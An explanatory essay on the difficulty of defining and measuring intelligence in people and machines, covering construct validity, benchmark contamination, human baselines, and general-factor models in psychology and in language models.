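# Why intelligence is hard to define and measure, and why AI benchmarks keep being replaced

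## What does it take to measure intelligence?

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. People have tried for more than a century to define it and measure it, first in children and adults and then in machines. Since 1950, computer scientists have proposed many feats, games and tests as measures of artificial intelligence (AI), including holding a conversation, winning at chess and, now, hundreds of written tests. No definition of intelligence has won lasting agreement, and researchers gave up or replaced most of the measures once machines did well on them. Some of the difficulty applies to people as well as machines, because an ability can't be measured directly the way the length of a table can.

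### Rulers, thermometers and tests

Before anyone made a ruler, people could tell which of two rods was longer by laying them side by side. If rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C, just as with numbers. Lengths also add like numbers: two 30-centimetre rods laid end to end are as long as one 60-centimetre rod. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, ordering and joining are together enough to justify assigning numbers to length. A ruler is little more than a row of equal units already joined, and anyone who doubts its readings can check them by comparing the rods directly.

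An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. People first judged temperature by touch. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the thermometer to show how a measure can improve on the judgement it started from. The expansion of mercury roughly matched how hot things felt. Different observers then read the same value off the column, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. By the time physicists had a theory of why heat expands mercury, the thermometer was a better measure of temperature than touch.

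Mathematical ability is even less like length, since nobody can lay one person's ability end to end with another's as they can with rods. Psychologists treat it as a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A tester cannot observe a construct directly and has to infer it from behaviour, so the choice of test partly determines what the score measures. A speed test in multiplication and a three-hour exam of proofs will put different people at the top, and no direct measurement can show which ranking is right.

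One option is to define a quality by the test used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. On that view, a quiz of mathematical ability cannot be wrong, because "mathematical ability" is just a name for whatever the quiz yields. Bridgman accepted that length measured by ruler and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses were, strictly, two quantities. By the same reasoning, a second quiz would define a second ability. Most people who set tests want to draw conclusions from the score about behaviour outside the test, so they need some evidence that the score supports those conclusions. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its makers name.

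Anyone who builds a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems, has the same obligation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks measure abstract constructs indirectly and that no definite metric for those constructs exists. Percentage scores make the measurement look more direct than it is.

### An arithmetic quiz

Suppose someone writes forty arithmetic word problems and calls them a test of "mathematical ability". An AI system gets 36 right, or 90 percent. A group of people take the same test and average 80 percent. The test's author concludes that the system has more mathematical ability than people do. That conclusion depends on several steps of reasoning, any of which could be wrong.

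The quiz author never defined mathematical ability. It might mean calculating without mistakes, turning a story into an equation, or finding a proof. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates a loose everyday idea (the "background concept") from an explicit definition (the "systematized concept"). The measuring instrument and the individual measurements come after the definition. The paper observes that AI researchers appear to jump straight from the loose idea to the instrument. The quiz author did the same, so two readers can accept the 90 percent score and disagree completely about what the system is good at. An explicit definition such as "solving word problems that take two to four steps of whole-number arithmetic" would be less interesting but much easier to check.

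The quiz's forty questions are a sample of all the problems its author might have set, and a lopsided sample misleads. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of exams that forbid calculators. Their setters pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict performance with larger numbers. Questions also require skills the author did not mean to test. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a real counterpart of the invented quiz, and its makers attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A wrong answer may therefore come from poor reading. Test-takers may also use a shortcut, which is a way to answer correctly without the ability in question. If every problem containing the word "altogether" calls for addition, a test-taker can add the numbers and ignore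 the story.

The next step is to turn answers into a score. Bean and colleagues describe GSM8K as a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short answers to the problems) and a metric (the answer must match the key exactly). Exact matching is easy to automate, but a poorly written marking program will reject "a dozen" where the key has "12". Chance also affects the score. If the forty problems are a random draw from a large pool, a score of 36 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77 to 96 percent for the true success rate, which includes the human average of 80 percent.

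A raw percentage also treats every question as equal. Psychologists often use a model that does not, and the simplest, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, fits on one line:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability that a given person answers a given question correctly. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50 percent; one more unit of ability raises it to about 73 percent. Fitting the model to many people's answers gives each question a difficulty and each person an ability on the same scale. But a good fit does not determine what the questions measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Forty questions that mainly tested reading might fit just as well. Scoring methods also differ in what they aim to measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI tests, contrasts a plain average with an estimate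 of which skills the test-taker has mastered, and warns that such results are not directly comparable. No scoring method can fix a quiz that has become too easy. If the best systems all get 39 or 40 of the 40 questions right, the quiz has reached saturation, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish them.

The 80 percent is the human baseline, the score people get on the test, which the author compares with the machine's. It depends heavily on which people take the test and how the author combines their answers. If five people each get 80 percent right and make their mistakes independently, their average score is 80 percent, but their majority answers score about 94 percent, above the machine. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks in understanding English.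 SuperGLUE's human score was an average of individual scores on one task and came from a majority vote on most of the others. On a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 items, 3 percent of the test, while the machines answered all of it. For a reading task, the researchers who built it had paid people $3.60 an hour, which may well have lowered the human score. In chess, by contrast, IBM measured its machine against the world champion. Readers need to know who was tested, and how, to understand what "better than people" means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, and how their conditions differed from the machine's.

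Most of the argument about machine intelligence is over the last step, the inference from score to ability. Cronbach and Meehl used a made-up test of proneness to anxiety to show how psychologists support this inference. Scores on the test correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none) and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against a rival explanation that the test measures academic ambition. No single result settles what the test measures, so the tester builds up a pattern of results that the construct predicts and rival explanations do not.

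*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues for applying this method to AI. Policymakers care little about a system's score on any one mathematics benchmark. But many benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and researchers can check whether the results are consistent with one another.

With people, much of this checking happened long ago. A teacher who sees a child score 36 out of 40 can safely guess, from experience with children, that the child can also count change and tell which of two prices is lower. A pocket calculator will beat the child on any page of sums, but nobody concludes that it has these other skills. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised the same worry about AI systems that take law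 exams, saying that a machine may be unable to do what a person with the same score can do. The largest inference is from test scores to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, though exact definitions differ and are disputed.

### What the machine has already read

Most of the systems that now take these tests are built around large language models. Each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights, and is trained on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Training software gives the network a passage, has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The software repeats this an immense number of times. A network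 can get better at continuing "seven times eight is" by learning some arithmetic or by storing the phrase, and the training procedure rewards both.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the correct result of a sum. Many recent models have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

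Machine-learning researchers' standard guard against memorisation is to set aside some of the data before training and test the finished system only on that portion, called the held-out test set. A system that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on it. When a laboratory trained on a few thousand examples of its own, it could keep the two sets separate with simple record-keeping.

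Developers now train models on much of the public web, so bookkeeping is no longer enough to keep test questions out of the training data. If the quiz author posts the forty problems online with their answers, the next model may well train on them. This is contamination, the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a system's training data. Besides exact copies, *Excess Separability* (2026) lists paraphrases, the document a question came from, and later discussions of the benchmark, all of which can raise scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions and synthetic data, and argues that these can remain in the training data after a developer has deleted every original question.

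Keeping a test secret does not always stop a model from answering from memory. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a private test in clinical genomics whose makers wrote the questions from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports were on the web, so a model could answer by recalling them. Contamination is even less clear-cut when a new question follows an old template. The quiz author might write forty new problems about trains and keep them secret, but the model has already trained on thousands of train problems that differ only in the numbers.

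Whether that should count against the model depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. If the author wants to know whether the system can solve standard word problems, practice on standard word problems is fair preparation, as it is for a schoolchild. If the author wants to know whether it can handle a kind of problem it has never met, the score is nearly worthless, even if the questions were kept in a safe. *Benchmark Contamination* therefore treats shared templates as a failure of construct validity, which cleaner data would not fix.

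Outsiders can seldom check whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, because developers usually keep the training text private. Even when the text is public, searching it for matching phrases misses paraphrases. One method works without access to the text. The order in which a benchmark lists its questions is arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions has very likely seen the file. But this method can't detect paraphrases or questions that appeared separately in the training text. For most models, testers still have to assume that the questions are unseen.

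### Yardsticks for machines since 1950

- **1950:** the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions two hidden players by text and must say which is the machine.
- **1997:** chess, in a match between IBM's Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov.
- **2016:** Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, in a match between Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol.
- **2010s:** shared test sets, on which many laboratories ran their systems and compared scores.
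- **2019 to 2026:** ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that aim to be easy for people and unfamiliar to machines.
- **2025 and 2026:** measures of real work, which use tasks like those that skilled people do in their jobs.

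## Why has no definition of intelligence won agreement?

### What the experts answered

In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers to define intelligence, and printed fourteen replies as a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Edward Thorndike of Columbia University's Teachers College called it the power of giving good responses "from the point of view of truth or fact". Lewis Terman of Stanford, who had produced the best-known American intelligence test, chose abstract thinking. Colvin preferred the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner the ability to adapt to fairly new situations. Herbert Woodrow offered "the capacity to acquire capacity".

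Some of the fourteen answers differ mainly in wording. Colvin acknowledged that learning and adapting to new problems were in a sense the same idea. In *Applied Intelligence*, Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko find two themes in several of the answers: learning from experience and adapting to the environment. Other answers conflict. M. E. Haggerty's list of the components of intelligence began with sensation and perception, but Terman thought the important differences between people lay elsewhere, since a person of very low intelligence may see, hear and balance a bicycle about as well as a genius.

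Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts. Learning and adapting were prominent again, and Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, note a new emphasis on metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking. Sixty-five years of research had not narrowed the range of answers. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that Sternberg and Detterman's framework for classifying the answers had fifty-five categories, and suggest that the experts may have moved further apart as psychology grew. Berg, in *Perspectives for viewing intellectual development throughout the life course*, also judged the later answers at least as diverse as the earlier ones.

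Researchers came closest to voting on a definition in December 1994, during a public quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and social class in the United States. The Wall Street Journal printed *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement of twenty-five conclusions. It defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. When a psychology journal reprinted the statement in 1997, Gottfredson included an account of how the signatures were gathered. Of the 131 academics invited to sign, 100 replied in time and 52 signed. Only four of the 48 who declined said they did so because they rejected the idea of general intelligence.

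That is weaker agreement on a definition than it looks. The invited academics could not change a word, and they had to accept or refuse the definition together with two dozen other claims, including contentious ones about average IQ differences between racial groups. The phrase "among other things" also meant that people could sign who might have disagreed about what the other things were.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They concluded that many of them say the same thing in different words, and picked out three common features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments.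 Their own definition combines the three: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (They also turned it into a formula.)

However, the word "goal" occurs in nine of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers and in only two of the thirty-five by psychologists. Terman's definition of intelligence as abstract thinking fits the summary only if one assumes that people think abstractly to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter allow for this by saying that definitions often agree when "suitably interpreted", but a reader who rejects the interpretation will not see the agreement.

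### Why the answers differ

Much of the difficulty is that "intelligence" covers several abilities, which people have in different amounts. Thorndike pointed out that the best of a thousand children at multiplying two-digit numbers mentally will not be the best at verbal puzzles, and he expected some such differences to remain even if all the children had identical training. Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues (1995) describe starker cases in *Intelligence*, a report for the American Psychological Association. Brazilian street children could do the arithmetic their trade required even though they had failed mathematics at school. Skilled bettors on harness races weighed up to seven variables together, and their ability to do so was unrelated to their intelligence test scores. Psychologists can accept all of these findings and still disagree about whether the street children and the bettors were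 showing intelligence.

Some definitions of intelligence describe what a person can do now, while others describe how readily the person could learn to do more. V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition included both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge itself. The difference matters when people have had unequal chances to learn. Neisser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English children to reproduce patterns in three materials. The Zambian children did better with wire, which was familiar to them, the English children did better with pencil and paper, and the two groups did equally well with clay. A tester who used only pencil and paper would have found the English children ahead and might have attributed their lead to greater capacity.

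Colvin saw that tests of vocabulary or arithmetic show what people have already learned, so they reveal the ability to learn only if everyone has had the same opportunity. A ten-year-old and a language model trained on much of the public web have not had the same opportunity. AI researchers also disagree about whether intelligence requires the ability to learn. Marvin Minsky's definition, the "ability to solve hard problems", would include a program that solves them but never improves, while Roger Schank's, "getting better over time", would exclude it. *Defining Intelligence*, a review covering psychology and computer science, calls for both fields to agree on what they mean by intelligence, achievement and expertise.

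Definitions also differ on whether humans set the standard. Most definitions of AGI assume that they do, whereas Legg and Hutter's applies to any agent. Loukides (2022), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, observes that people ask birds to be intelligent about numbers and language but never ask humans to be intelligent about the things birds do. A boreal chickadee stores as many as 80,000 seeds in separate places and remembers where they are. The bird is a poor reasoner with an unusual ability if humans are the standard, but it does rather well if the standard is success in its own surroundings, though the range of those surroundings is narrow.

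Even those who take humans as the standard for intelligence have to say which humans. Sternberg and Kaufman cite research in which Chewa adults in Zambia considered cooperativeness and obedience important to intelligence, and report that *ngware*, a word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in dealing with other people. A quick, argumentative child might seem rather slow by these standards but bright by one that values quickness.

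Thorndike's phrase "good responses" describes behaviour. L. L. Thurstone put more weight on an inner process, the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction and try out alternatives in imagination before acting. Suppose one program multiplies by working through the steps and another looks up each answer in a table. On the questions in the table, the two programs behave identically, so they are equally intelligent by a definition based on behaviour, but not necessarily by one based on process. Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by their conversation relied on behaviour. So did Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme for grading AI systems, whose designers, Scientific American reports, looked at what a system can do and set aside how it does it.

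People argue about the definition partly because "intelligent" is a compliment, unlike a neutral word such as "tall", and withholding it has done harm. Loukides points to what Americans wrote in the nineteenth century about the intelligence of women, Asians, Africans and the Irish. In a milder dispute, the psychologist Howard Gardner counts skilled use of the body as one of several "intelligences", while critics accept that dancers have this skill but would rather call it a talent. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle which word is right.

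Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares "intelligence" with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. Such words both describe and praise, so competent speakers keep disputing them whatever the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. This account slightly oversimplifies the dispute, because people also disagree about whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, and more evidence can help resolve that disagreement.

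### Can researchers do without a definition?

In a 1923 magazine article, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring proposed defining measurable intelligence, to begin with, as whatever intelligence tests test. He started from the observation that when a large group of people take two intelligence tests, the differences between people are roughly the same on both. He used the word "intelligence" for whatever the tests have in common, until further observation could justify a wider meaning. He likened it to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and likened special abilities to the machines that use the power.

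In the 1921 symposium, Terman had already warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a particular scale. Sternberg and colleagues call Boring's definition circular, since psychologists devised the tests to measure intelligence and cannot then use them to define it. They add that, in practice, a test that measures something new, or measures the same thing better, will look like a bad test if psychologists judge it by its agreement with the old ones.

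The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Boring offered his definition as a starting point, and the agreement between different tests was a discovery that could have turned out otherwise. But whoever chose which tests to count as intelligence tests already had some idea of intelligence in mind. Boring's own article shows the practical problem with his definition. Critics had complained that timed tests penalise people who work slowly but accurately. Boring replied that such people have less power and have to climb the hill in low gear. Two years earlier, Colvin had asked for tests on which speed would matter little, so that careful and ponderous thinkers could show their ability. If intelligence is defined as what the timed tests test, Colvin's request cannot count as a criticism of them.

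Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called words like intelligence "suitcase words" because people pack many different things into them. The remedy is to study memory, planning, learning and the rest separately. Engineers mostly work this way already. For example, a team building a route planner needs a good account of routes but doesn't need to define intelligence. Loukides goes further and argues that the word should have no single definition, because a search engine and a self-driving car have to be good at different things.

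This is good advice for engineers, but it leaves psychologists without a rule for when to stop dividing intelligence into parts. J. P. Guilford sorted mental abilities by five kinds of operation, four kinds of content and six kinds of product, which makes 120 categories. Urbina and Dillon report that researchers found factors to fill about a hundred of them. A list of separate abilities also does not explain why, in people, they tend to go together. Thorndike did not believe in a single general power, but he noted that a twelve-year-old at the fifth percentile on the tests will rarely be above average over any large area of mental activity.

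Another view is that a science can make progress before it defines its subject. Neisser and colleagues are not dismayed that experts disagree, because research rarely begins with agreed definitions, though it may eventually lead to them. Temperature is a good precedent. People were using thermometers in the seventeenth century, but the chemist Joseph Black did not clearly separate temperature from quantity of heat until the eighteenth (a bath of warm water can melt more ice than a cup of boiling water, although it is cooler). Lord Kelvin's temperature scale, which does not depend on the properties of any one substance, dates from 1848. Psychologists have made similar progress on a smaller scale, since test scores predict school achievement fairly well without an agreed definition of intelligence.

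But measuring intelligence differs from measuring temperature in several ways. Two objects left in contact long enough reach the same temperature, so any acceptable thermometer must give the same reading for both. Psychologists have no comparable way to establish that two people are equally intelligent. Physicists could study how mercury and alcohol expand when thermometers using them gave slightly different readings, but psychologists have no accepted theory for deciding which of two intelligence tests is wrong when they rank people differently. Pupils and AI developers can also raise scores by preparing for a test, a problem that doesn't arise with thermometers.

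Black's work also gives some support to Minsky, since part of the progress came from splitting one loose idea into two exact ones. Physicists took more than two centuries to work out what temperature is, so the failure to agree on intelligence between 1921 and 1986 is not conclusive. But it is worrying for psychologists that decades of better tests did not bring the experts on intelligence closer together, as better thermometers did for physicists.

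### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

There may also be no single thing to define. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that different problems require different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their minds are changing so fast that they plan poorly for the long term.

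Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disputes the usual evidence for general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*. Lupyan thinks the tests reflect current cultural values and conditions. High-school students now pass calculus classes that would have been far beyond people a few hundred years ago, but this does not mean the students are more intelligent than their ancestors. They have inherited more knowledge, and schools have changed what they teach.

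Gottfredson's statement gives the standard reply. According to the statement, intelligence tests all measure the same intelligence, whether they use words or numbers or only shapes and simple ideas such as up and down. It adds that IQ is strongly related to educational, occupational and economic outcomes, probably more so than any other single measurable human trait. If scores reflected only what a particular school had taught, results from such different tests would be less likely to agree. The link between IQ and later outcomes is weaker evidence against Lupyan, because a test that captured what a culture values would also predict success in that culture's schools and jobs. Serpell's experiment also suggests that even copying a pattern can depend on which materials a child grew up with.

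None of this answers Gopnik, who denies that any single ability could handle all the tasks people face. Gottfredson means by "general" an ability that helps with a great many of them. Both could be right, because test scores can rise and fall together across people even if no mind is good at everything. Similarly, children who sprint well often jump well too, but nobody can train one body to be the best possible at both sprinting and the marathon. Thorndike held roughly this combination of views in 1921. He thought that a person's score on one kind of test is a useful guide to their scores on the others, but that it is a mistake to suppose a single power determines them all. The correlations behind this argument come from people, however, and need not hold for machines.

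## What do intelligence tests measure in people, and do they work on machines?

### Sorting schoolchildren

Intelligence testing began without a settled definition of intelligence, because schools in Paris were planning special classes and needed a way to decide which children should go into them. The French psychologist Binet (1905) complained in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* that doctors listened at length to the parents and scarcely looked at the child. Parents had reasons to make a child seem bright or dull, since some institutions offered free board and lodging. Binet wanted an examination of about twenty minutes that tested the child directly.

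Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a scale made up of small tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly harder one, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a cube of white wood. The examiner compares the child's results with those of normal children of various ages to work out how many years ahead or behind the child is. Binet kept only tasks that had proved useful in trials with children, and he mocked psychologists who invented tests from theory alone.

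Binet thought the core of intelligence was judgment, or good sense. He worded some questions to invite absurd answers, which he found more revealing than ordinary mistakes. He also tried to keep schooling from affecting the results, so the child had nothing to read or write. But a school could use the scale without accepting any of this, as long as it picked out the right children. Binet himself said that the scale put children in order but did not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length. He thought the ordering was enough for practical purposes.

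### Spearman's discovery

The English psychologist Charles Spearman had meanwhile found a way to study intelligence without saying what it was. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he declined to assume in advance which mental activity deserved the name. He ranked schoolchildren by anything with a plausible claim to it, including examination results, teachers' opinions of who was bright and, in a village school, the oldest pupil's opinion of who had common sense. He also tested how finely the children could distinguish musical pitches. (Francis Galton, who according to Minton (1998) was the first to try to measure intelligence, had believed that it depended on sharp senses.)

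The rankings agreed with one another far more than Spearman's readers would have guessed. At one preparatory school, the average correlations for classics, French, English and mathematics ran from 0.77 down to 0.67. Pitch discrimination, the ability to tell notes apart, correlated 0.66 with classics and 0.45 with mathematics. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40). Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on one common function "or group of functions", but he left open what it was. Later researchers have found the same pattern of positive correlations across many tests.

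To extract a general factor (*g*) from such correlations, a statistician supposes that each person's score on a test has two parts:

score on test *i* = *λᵢ* × *g* + something specific to test *i*

The number *λᵢ*, the test's loading, is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a pattern puzzle 0.6. The correlation should then be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and patterns, and 0.42 between arithmetic and patterns.

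In practice, the statistician knows the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. Here, (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of vocabulary's loading of 0.8. The squared loading is also the share of the test's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for. For the three tests, the shares are 64, 49 and 36 percent, or about 50 percent on average. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

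Three tests are too few to check the model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test brings the number of correlations to six, with only four loadings to explain them, so the model can fail to fit them. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.5, the model predicts that it will correlate 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the others. With dozens of tests, a computer finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations.

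A single general factor, *g*, rarely explains all of the correlations between test scores. Spearman noticed that his two Latin tests shared something extra with each other, as did his two French tests. In 1993 John Carroll published a synthesis of hundreds of data sets. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes his model as having three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists have since merged this model with Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem, and stored knowledge. The result, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, now guides the design of most major clinical tests.

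### Other ways to get the same correlations

Psychologists have proposed brain size, processing speed and working memory, among others, as the real thing in the head behind *g* that makes people good or bad at all the tests. None is generally accepted as the single cause, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues point out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006).

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) credits Godfrey Thomson with seeing as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. Thomson supposed that the mind has many small abilities, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. Say there are 100 bonds, unrelated to one another. The vocabulary test uses a random 64 of them, the arithmetic test 49 and the pattern puzzle 36. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share 31.36 bonds on average,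 so their correlation will be about 31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56. The other two pairs come out at 0.48 and 0.42. These are the correlations from the earlier example, although this model contains no general ability.

A modern version of Thomson's model is "statistically indistinguishable" from Spearman's, according to *Measuring mental capacity*, even though the two describe the brain very differently. Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson only restated Spearman's ideas from another starting point. This argument has some merit, because a person with many strong bonds would do well on nearly everything, much like a person with a high *g*.

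Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which they call mutualism, and introduced it by way of lakes. Suppose that lakes with cleaner water also have more kinds of fish and plants. A biologist would not need a general factor of lake quality to explain this, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Mental abilities may do the same as a child grows up. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop strategies, for instance, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. In their model, each ability grows according to

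d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the level of the ability, *aᵢ* its growth rate, *Kᵢ* the limit it would reach on its own and *Mᵢⱼ* the help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, that is, when each ability has reached its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. Take two abilities whose limits are unrelated but vary equally, and let each gain a quarter of the other's level. Their final levels will correlate 2(0.25) / (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47, which is typical of pairs of mental tests in people.

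*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains that a mutualist model in which all abilities help one another equally implies exactly the same table of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Factor analysis uses only that table, so it can't distinguish the two models, however large the sample. But the models differ on what *g* is. If *g* is a cause, it resembles the temperature behind the readings of several poor thermometers. On the mutualist account, it is more like an economic index, which summarizes the performance of many companies but doesn't make any of them profitable.

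Other kinds of evidence might settle the question, but they haven't so far. Brain damage sometimes removes one skill and spares the rest, which is hard to explain if, as Thomson proposed, most tests draw on overlapping bonds. Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism on the grounds that it predicts correlations that start low and rise through childhood, whereas *g* is already stable at age three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that Gignac's main premise is wrong. All three explanations may well be partly true.

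### What the scores predict, and why they rose

Modern testers usually report intelligence as an IQ, a score scaled so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. According to Neisser and colleagues, IQ correlates about 0.5 with school grades, 0.55 with total years of education and 0.3 to 0.5 with measures of job performance. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance in grades unexplained. It means that about two thirds of the pupils in the top half for IQ will also be in the top half for grades, compared with one half if the two were unrelated. IQ is therefore useful to a school, but it is not a reliable way to judge an individual child.

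Around 2000, researchers broadly agreed that specific abilities added little predictive power beyond *g*, but more recent studies have found that they do matter, according to *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*. Successful prediction doesn't show that *g* is a single thing in the brain, since economic indexes, which combine many measures, also predict things.

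In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that average IQ scores had been rising by roughly three points a decade in many industrial countries. Test publishers had obscured the rise by resetting the average to 100 with each new edition. At that rate, an average person of 1930 would score about 82 by the standards of 1990, and about a fifth of the population of 1930 would score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. It isn't plausible that so many people were intellectually disabled. Genes can't change that quickly, so the causes of the rise must be mainly environmental, such as better schooling and health.

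The gains were especially large on abstract pattern puzzles, which many psychologists had regarded as the test of fluid intelligence least affected by schooling. In 2004 the Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues analysed five sets of older and newer results and found that the gains were not simply increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. An IQ test can therefore rank people well within one generation but give misleading comparisons between generations.

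### When the same score means different things

That comparison lacks measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In the Rasch model described earlier, this means each question must have the same difficulty for both groups. Psychologists check in stages whether the same tests cluster together in both groups, whether each test has the same loading in both, and whether people at the same level of the factor get the same average score in both. If the last condition fails, a gap between the groups' averages may come from the test itself.

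This assumption is much less safe when comparing people with machines than when comparing grandparents with grandchildren. Clinicians often ask a patient to repeat a string of digits. Most adults manage about seven, and those who manage more tend to do a little better at other mental tasks, so the result is weak evidence of a person's other mental abilities. A two-line computer program can repeat a million digits, but, like the pocket calculator's sums, this is no evidence of any other ability.

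The link can also fail in people. Binet described a girl whose memory he measured as much better than his own, but whom he judged to be severely lacking in intelligence. Such cases are rare enough in children to be worth reporting, but a tester has no reason to expect a machine's abilities to occur together as they do in people.

Testers also can't separate intelligence from instruction in a language model the way Binet did in children. He could treat a child as if the child had never learned to read, but a language model has no ability with words until it is trained on text.

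### A general factor across language models

Abilities might still be correlated in machines, though perhaps in a different pattern than in people. Researchers can check by giving many models the same benchmarks and treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on twelve tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in the human studies the paper cites.

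Other samples give similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounted for 90 percent across 19 models and five benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier analysis of 29 models, found weaker correlations and favoured three factors over one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that those correlations averaged 0.56.

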